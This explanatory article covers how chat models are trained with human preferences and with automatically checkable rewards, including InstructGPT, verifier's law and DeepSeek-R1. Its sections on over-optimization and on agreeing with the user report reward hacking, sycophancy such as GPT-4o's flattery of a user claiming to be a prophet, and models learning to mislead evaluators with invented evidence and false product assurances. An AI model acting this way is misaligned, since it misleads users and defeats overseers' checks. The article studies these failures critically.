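# Chat models and AI systems for checkable tasks: how each is trained, how its answers are verified, and why mathematics is the usual testbed

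## What a chat model is, and what makes a task checkable

A chat model is a computer program that answers open requests in conversation. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. People ask such a model to draft a letter of complaint or to talk them through a hard decision, and no program can decide whether the reply is right, because many different replies would do. These are *open-ended tasks*. For other requests, such as finding the sum of two numbers or writing code that puts a list of names in alphabetical order, a few lines of software can check the reply. These are *checkable tasks*, usually called "verifiable" in research papers.

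Whether a task is checkable matters during training, because its answers can be scored without a human, and afterwards, because anyone can count how often the model is right.

### From predicting words to answering questions

Every chat model is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, each *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word). The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts with next-word prediction. Software feeds the network passages from a huge collection of text, compares its probabilities with the word that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is", training raises the probability of "Paris". The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities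 of its words, each given the words before it, and training raises that product for real passages. To write something new, the software picks a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A network with only this training mostly just continues text. Given a question, it may write four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. It also learns common mistakes along with common facts. So developers train it further. In one common step, they collect requests paired with good replies, such as "How long should I boil an egg?" followed by a two-line answer, and train the network on these pairs using the same word prediction.

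Another step is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the software changes the network's numbers to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the task is 17 × 24 and the model tries 398, 408 and 418. A checker gives 408 one point and the others none, and the adjustment makes 408 a more likely answer. Nobody has shown the model how to multiply, so whatever it learns about multiplying comes from the ways of working that earned points.

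The source of the score depends on the task. For open-ended tasks, developers usually take it from a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For checkable tasks, a program can score the answer directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The companies behind the leading products of 2026, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train their models on both kinds of task. The same model therefore often both consoles users after a bad day and solves olympiad problems, though it was trained for each with different signals.

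### Three kinds of check

A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. The simplest one compares it with a known answer. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, the software takes the last number in the model's reply and checks whether it is 204. This check takes almost no time and ignores the model's reasoning.

This kind of comparison doesn't work for computer programs, because thousands of different programs can sort a list correctly. Programs are instead checked with tests, which are inputs paired with the outputs they should produce. For example, a sorting program should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2, and an empty list when given an empty list. The checking software runs the program on each input and compares the result with the expected output. Running code can also check more unusual results, such as an attack that Anthropic's AI produced on HAWK, a digital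 signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack was extremely easy to confirm. It ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys and forged signatures.

The remaining kind of check is a formal proof. An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step. This needs no answer key, so it works for theorems that nobody has proved before. But the program can only check the theorem as the author stated it. Green makes this point about a claimed speed-up of attacks on the AES cipher, saying that a Lean proof helps but is very sensitive to how one formulates the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts.

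### Why checking can be easier than solving

Some tasks take far longer to do than to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku, for example, can take an hour of trying digits and backing out of dead ends. Checking a completed grid means confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, which takes a person about a minute and a computer almost no time.

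Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes almost as much work as computing it, because anyone who wants to be sure of a proposed total has to add all 900 columns themselves. Casting out nines is quicker, but it misses an answer with two digits swapped. The task is still checkable, which shows that a task can be checkable without being much easier to check than to do.

An essay, by contrast, is harder to check than to write. A writer can make thirty factual statements in an hour, and a careful reader may need a day to check them all. Wei gives a more extreme example, a made-up diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but would take years to test on a general population. Chat models produce fluent text very quickly, so much of their output takes longer to check than to generate.

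People can also improve this asymmetry by doing work beforehand. Once somebody has added the two 900-digit numbers and stored the total, they can check any later attempt by comparing digits. An answer key does the same for a competition problem. Checking an unfamiliar program by reading its code is slow and tedious, but a good set of tests makes it quick, and practice sites such as LeetCode rely on such tests. Preparation has limits, though. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous Dutch players would settle many replies immediately, but it wouldn't help the checker with an obscure defender from the second division.

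In each of these cases, somebody did the work once, in advance, and the result can be used to check millions of attempts. This suits training well, because reinforcement learning needs that many attempts. It helps much less when a user asks a new question that has no answer key.

### What training needs from a check

Not every check is good enough to train on. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

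- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Applied to four ordinary jobs, they come out roughly like this.

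| Job | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problem with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right number | No; an answer is right or wrong |
| Program with tests | Yes, once people agree what it should do | Usually | Yes | Depends on how much the tests cover | Partly; the share of tests passed |
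| News summary | For the facts, yes; for what to leave out, no | No, if a person must read both texts | Only with many readers or an automatic judge | No; readers differ | Partly; readers can rank summaries |
| Medical advice | Partly; doctors disagree, and patients differ | No; the outcome may take months | No | No; patients recover or worsen for other reasons | Hardly |

The lack of a continuous reward in the top row is a smaller problem than it seems. Wei notes that averaging many right-or-wrong results gives a graded score, so a model that solves 31 of 100 problems scores higher than one that solves 28.

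Some tasks in the lower rows can also be checked, at least in part. A program can check whether every figure in a news summary also occurs in the article, and whether the summary stays under 100 words. A medical question with four options and a marked answer is as checkable as an algebra problem. But a summary can pass both checks and still mislead, and a model can do well in a medical exam without being good at asking patients the right questions. Developers generally make an open-ended job checkable by reducing it to a narrower task, and they then have to judge how much of the original job that task still covers.

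Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a shorter list in 2025 that is more about practice than grading. A task suits this kind of training if its environment is *resettable* (the model can start afresh), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (some automatic process can score each attempt). The last two overlap with Wei's properties, but resetting has no counterpart in Wei's list. Medicine is awkward partly because a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier condition to try another drug, the way a model can restart the same equation.

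### Verifier's law and the trouble with factoring

Wei draws a general claim from the five properties, called "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei sensibly reasons that a neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments, and that a fast, accurate check allows many adjustments with plenty of information in each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one, where any proposed packing is easy to check and any two are easy to rank.

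Wei's other evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also says, a benchmark that lacks the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks are nearly all checkable, and we can't tell from their record how AI would have done on benchmarks that are hard to check. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for how verifiable a task is.

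The obvious test for the law is a task that is easy to check but has remained hard to do. Factoring large whole numbers is the standard candidate. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime, but in 1732 Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417, which can be confirmed by hand in a few minutes. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring numbers hundreds of digits long on ordinary computers, although Steven Bellovin of Columbia University estimates in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the problem has been studied for about 350 years. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, probably depends on factoring being hard.

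In publicly known cases, AI has so far helped with factoring only through engineering. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. The public record stood at 896 bits on 1 December 2026, and the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the year's gains to faster engineering. It estimates that a 2,048-bit number, a standard RSA size, is still about 35 billion times harder to factor.

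Factoring has four of Wei's five properties but lacks continuous reward. As far as anyone knows, a wrong guess at a factor gives no usable hint about how far off it was, whereas a slightly-too-large hexagon is visibly better than a much-too-large one. Averaging over many numbers doesn't fix this. A model could get steadily better at six-digit numbers by learning to try small divisors, but that method would never finish on a 600-digit number. So a model can learn very little from a check that is instant and flawless if practically every attempt fails.

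Events in the first week of December 2026 complicate the example. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, interprets the agency's wording as a reference to 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, because the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap. Bellovin infers from the same fact that AI has made no progress on factoring. Days earlier, Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery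 is not a threat, cryptographers say*, had described social-media claims that RSA was broken as false. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and whose warning covered both RSA and elliptic curves. From the public record, outsiders can say only that factoring still appears to be hard.

If Valsorda is right, there was also a case in Wei's favour that same week. Checking a guessed elliptic-curve key is about as easy as checking a pair of factors, and the problem of finding the key had also gone unsolved for decades. The companies have not disclosed their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether training against a checker contributed much to the result.

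No unsolved problem could refute the law outright, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". A defender can always answer that a fast method for factoring doesn't exist, or that AI hasn't found it yet. But factoring does rule out the stronger reading that many people take away, that easy checking guarantees success. A more modest version seems safer. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentator's summary of a 2026 talk, attributes to Karpathy the view that AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly sets the order. The talk also stressed a different cause, what AI companies choose to put into training. Chess ability jumped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, although chess was no easier to check for the later model. The summary treats that jump as proof that ability follows the training material.

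### What "reliable" means

In Wei's sense, a model has solved a task when it gets the right answer. People who depend on a model need more than that. They need *reliability*, which covers three separate things: correctness, consistency, and the ability to detect when an answer may be wrong.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and a chat model can fail at this because the software draws each word from a set of probabilities. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of 100 questions correctly. The first always gets the same 70 right, while the second has a 70% chance of getting any given question right. Asking the first model again doesn't help, because its answers don't change. With the second, a user can ask several times and take the most common answer, which will usually be correct.

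A model is good at recognizing when it may be wrong if its expressions of doubt line up with its errors. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with "90% sure" should be right. If a model makes 30 mistakes in 100 answers, it is far safer to use when it flags 28 of them as doubtful than when it states all 100 answers flatly. Measuring this, like measuring how often a model is right, requires a way to decide which answers were correct, and a checkable task provides one. Consistency can be measured without knowing which answers are correct, by asking the same question twice, but a model can be consistent and wrong every time.

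## Training a model to write what people prefer

For open-ended tasks, developers can show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses thousands of these choices to build a scoring system for replies, then trains the model to write replies that score highly. RLHF follows two stages in which the model only imitates text.

### Imitating text

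During pretraining, the software measures how badly the network predicted each passage. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $w_t$ is the word in position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the network gave that word after the words before it. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", that word adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the network to lower the average. The loss depends only on what somebody wrote, true or not, which is one of several reasons pretrained models make false statements.

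Fine-tuning on example answers applies the same loss to text that people wrote for the purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents an early case, InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good replies, and the training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. Good examples take a long time to write, however, and unlike comparisons of the model's own replies, they don't show which of those replies are bad.

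### From comparisons to a score

In the next stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI then built a *reward model* by taking a language model, removing the layer that produces word probabilities, and training the rest to produce a single number for any prompt and reply.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

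$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and the other reply scores 1.0. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another reply's score.

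The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training then widens the gap between the scores if the person picked the higher-scoring answer and narrows it if they picked the other. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability.

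The calculation uses only a prompt, two texts and a record of which text somebody picked, with no information about whether either text is true. Suppose the question is when Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole. Reply A is a vivid paragraph with the wrong date, and reply B is only the correct date, "14 December 1911". If 73 people in 100 pick A, the best-fitting scores put A about one point ahead. The same votes would give the same scores if A had the right date and B the wrong one. Accuracy can raise a score only if the people choosing notice it and care about it.

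### Training against the score

In the final stage, the model writes replies to new prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn higher scores from the reward model. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

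Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a copy from before this stage. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The *KL divergence* measures this drift. It is the average, over the replies the model now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. A reply that has become 20 times as likely contributes about 3.0. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of drift.

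When $\beta$ is small, the penalty is weak, and training can turn a moderate majority preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose the starting model writes the two replies from before, A and B, equally often, and their scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, a standard result that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) build on in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. With $\beta$ at 10, the model writes A 52% of the time. At 1, it writes A 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. At 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time and almost never writes B, although 27% of people prefer B.

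The contractors preferred replies from the full-size InstructGPT, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to the full-size GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT was also more truthful in some ways. On tasks such as summarizing, where the reply should contain only information from the source, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. So a method that never checks facts can still improve accuracy if the people comparing replies penalize the errors they can see.

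### Who compares, and what they value

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly with a screening test. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for roughly one pair in four a different contractor might have picked the other reply. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%.

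What developers tell these people to value also shapes the result. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say was what they really cared about. The instructions also asked contractors to reward modesty about what can be known, and the researchers suspect that this made the model hedge too much. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. (The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.)

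Some labels may not record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot, and that this is common for judgments about values. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem for training a model on contested moral questions, but probably a smaller one for training it to judge which of two emails reads better, because people's tastes there are likely to be steadier.

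### When the score rises and quality falls

Even when people's preferences are steady and thoughtful, training can go wrong because the chat model learns from a reward model, an imperfect imitation of people's judgments, rather than directly from people. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, reinforcement learning will train the chat model to produce more of it. This is over-optimization, a form of reward hacking in which the chat model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

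Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the smaller ones and tracked both scores. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

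They ran this with reinforcement learning and also with a simpler method, *best-of-n*, which samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. According to the formula, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce a better model at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

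The obvious remedy is more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either $\log M$ or $K$, whichever is smaller, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed drift. Developers should therefore let the allowed drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past that point, further drift brings no more real gain and risks over-optimization. Leaving constants aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but both studies used a large model in place of humans, so neither measured how fast real readers become dissatisfied.

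Over-optimization looks like success to a developer because the score keeps rising. It can be detected only by judging the replies in another way, such as asking new readers. A common symptom is longer replies, because if these won more often in the comparisons, a reward model may score replies higher just for being long. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The model's answers became longer and worse.

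### Agreeing with the user

Another symptom is *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues trace how models acquire it from people. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model scores those replies higher, and training makes them more common. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 10% of the time, and replies that agree with the claim score 0.2 points higher than replies that correct it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model agrees 45% of the time under the ideal solution described earlier. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, though, there is almost no agreement for training to amplify.

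They tested this with questions that included a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they collected 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n selection then made models more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but the exceptions are common enough to matter.

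Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. Users do this when they click the thumbs-up button in a chat product, and OpenAI had a problem with this kind of data in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI released it over two days, 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like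 both "god" and a "prophet", to whom the model replied with a message beginning "That's incredibly powerful."

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI believes that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the causes.

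OpenAI missed warnings about the update before releasing it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It relied instead on its automated evaluations, which looked good, and on a small group of users who tried the update and liked it. It was therefore using user approval to check a model trained partly on user approval. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when these measurements look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also conceded that a single default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

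Training on satisfaction can make a model less truthful as well as more agreeable. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false assurances rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model had mostly kept track of the facts, but its claims depended on them much less. These were small models, and the training rewarded satisfaction before the customer could discover the truth, so the percentages probably don't carry over to commercial products. They do show that the method can make false or unsupported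 claims much more common when the people giving feedback can't check what they are told.

### Do evaluators approve more wrong answers?

The GPT-4o and shopping cases both involve users' satisfaction. Paid evaluators, whose job is to find errors, might be harder to fool. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, all with known answers. They recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

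After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were correct hardly any more often. On the passage task, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. When the researchers trained the model using the correct answers instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often.

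Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) have since questioned part of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could reward little besides persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

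The criticism seems right about the size of the effect, since developers would normally give both models the text in question. But the new experiment covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result is also unresolved, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too, and the reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem rather than from a reward model. So the experiments do not establish how much ordinary RLHF misleads careful evaluators. There is stronger evidence that training on users' immediate approval encourages false or flattering answers, and Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened in real products.

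### Where preference is the right measure

Human preference is still a useful training signal when the quality of an answer depends on how readers respond to it. Suppose someone asks for help writing to a friend whose father has died. A good letter is warm without being sugary and doesn't turn into advice, and the only test of whether a draft achieves this is how readers respond. The same is true of whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, or whether a reply addresses what the person was really asking.

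Much of what people ask chat models for has no single correct answer. In the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. People can also recognize qualities they could not have specified in advance. For example, most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful, though few could write down rules for tact.

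Problems arise when one score has to cover both writing quality and accuracy. A letter can be beautifully phrased and give the wrong date for the funeral, and a reader who doesn't know the date will rate it highly for its phrasing. Newer training methods therefore use preferences for only part of the training. Lambert writes that the last stage of training for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

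## Training a model on answers a program can check

On a checkable task, developers can score the answers with a program instead of a reward model. The rest of the training resembles RLHF. This method is called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Lambert, who helped coin the name, recalls that the team first planned to name it after "ground truth", the one correct answer. The final name fits better because it also covers tasks like writing code, where many different programs can be correct.

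### One round of training

Developers start with problems that have known answers or tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker scores each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The software then adjusts the model so that solutions scoring above the average for their problem become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It must put its final answer in a box, which is mathematical formatting that a program can easily find. The solution scores 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise.

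Much of the research uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from DeepSeek, the maker of R1. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a half-written answer how well it will score. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO does without the second network and compares each solution with the others in its group. If the scores in the group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage* of a solution with score $r$ is:

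$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add to zero. Rarer results have larger advantages, whether positive or negative, so each one affects training more. If only one solution in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each of them gets only +0.38.

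The software then adjusts the network to increase this quantity, averaged over the words of all the solutions:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a word's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. The clip function replaces any $\rho$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the quantity for a word in a correct solution grows until the word is 1.2 times as likely as before. Training then stops pushing the word's probability up. For a word in a wrong solution, training stops pushing the probability down once the word is 0.8 times as likely as before. These limits keep a few samples from changing the model too much at once. DeepSeek set a much looser $\varepsilon$ of 10 for the first stage of R1 because a low limit kept the model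 from learning from many words. Developers often also subtract a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, as in RLHF.

Every word in a solution gets the same advantage. If a solution reaches the correct answer of 77 through two mistakes that cancel out, training makes both mistakes more likely.

### Why the problems must suit the model

If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight are right. In either case, the scores don't change the network. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify this as a limitation of the method, since the problems that would most extend a model's abilities are the ones it always fails.

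If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong solutions with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. That is 90% for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred tries, and under 1% for one it solves once in a thousand. Problems that are too easy are just as bad, since one the model solves 99 times in a hundred also gives a mixed group only 8% of the time.

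The right difficulty also changes during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for 20 passes over one set of problems. The model came from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. The share of problems it solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%, so by the end most of the computing went into problems from which it could learn little more.

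Developers therefore filter problems by difficulty. Cai and colleagues count how many attempts the model needs to solve each problem, from one to more than 256. They then choose a range of difficulty that favours hard problems but still includes enough that the model sometimes solves. When most of the problems are too hard for the model, they add easier ones, because training on only the hardest would produce mostly groups of eight failed attempts.

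### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully on a large scale. DeepSeek's account of R1, which *Nature* published in 2025, is far more detailed than OpenAI's account of o1. DeepSeek's checkable problems included 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming-contest problems, along with science and logic questions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct.

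DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, an experiment in training a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. It skipped fine-tuning on example answers because it thought human examples might limit what the model would try. The only instruction was to write the reasoning first and then the answer, each between markers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to exploit the reward model's flaws. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question.

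On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it further, to 86.7%. Both of these higher scores are well above the average human competitor's.

The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of words to thousands on hard problems, although it was not rewarded for length. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. The model checked its work more often, tried other approaches, and at one point in training suddenly began writing "wait" far more often. Guo and colleagues present this as a model developing strategies without being shown them. But they also say that the pretraining text contained much worked reasoning, including many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero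 may have learned when to use strategies it had already picked up, rather than inventing them.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. The model also wrote poorly. So for R1, DeepSeek started again from the same pretrained model and alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on AIME 2024 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model judges replies to open-ended requests.

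| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After more fine-tuning, including general writing | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After final reinforcement learning, with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of its reasoning written in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's accuracy. The second round of fine-tuning was much larger than the first, with about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated. In the last stage, DeepSeek used its preference-based reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps,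 because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

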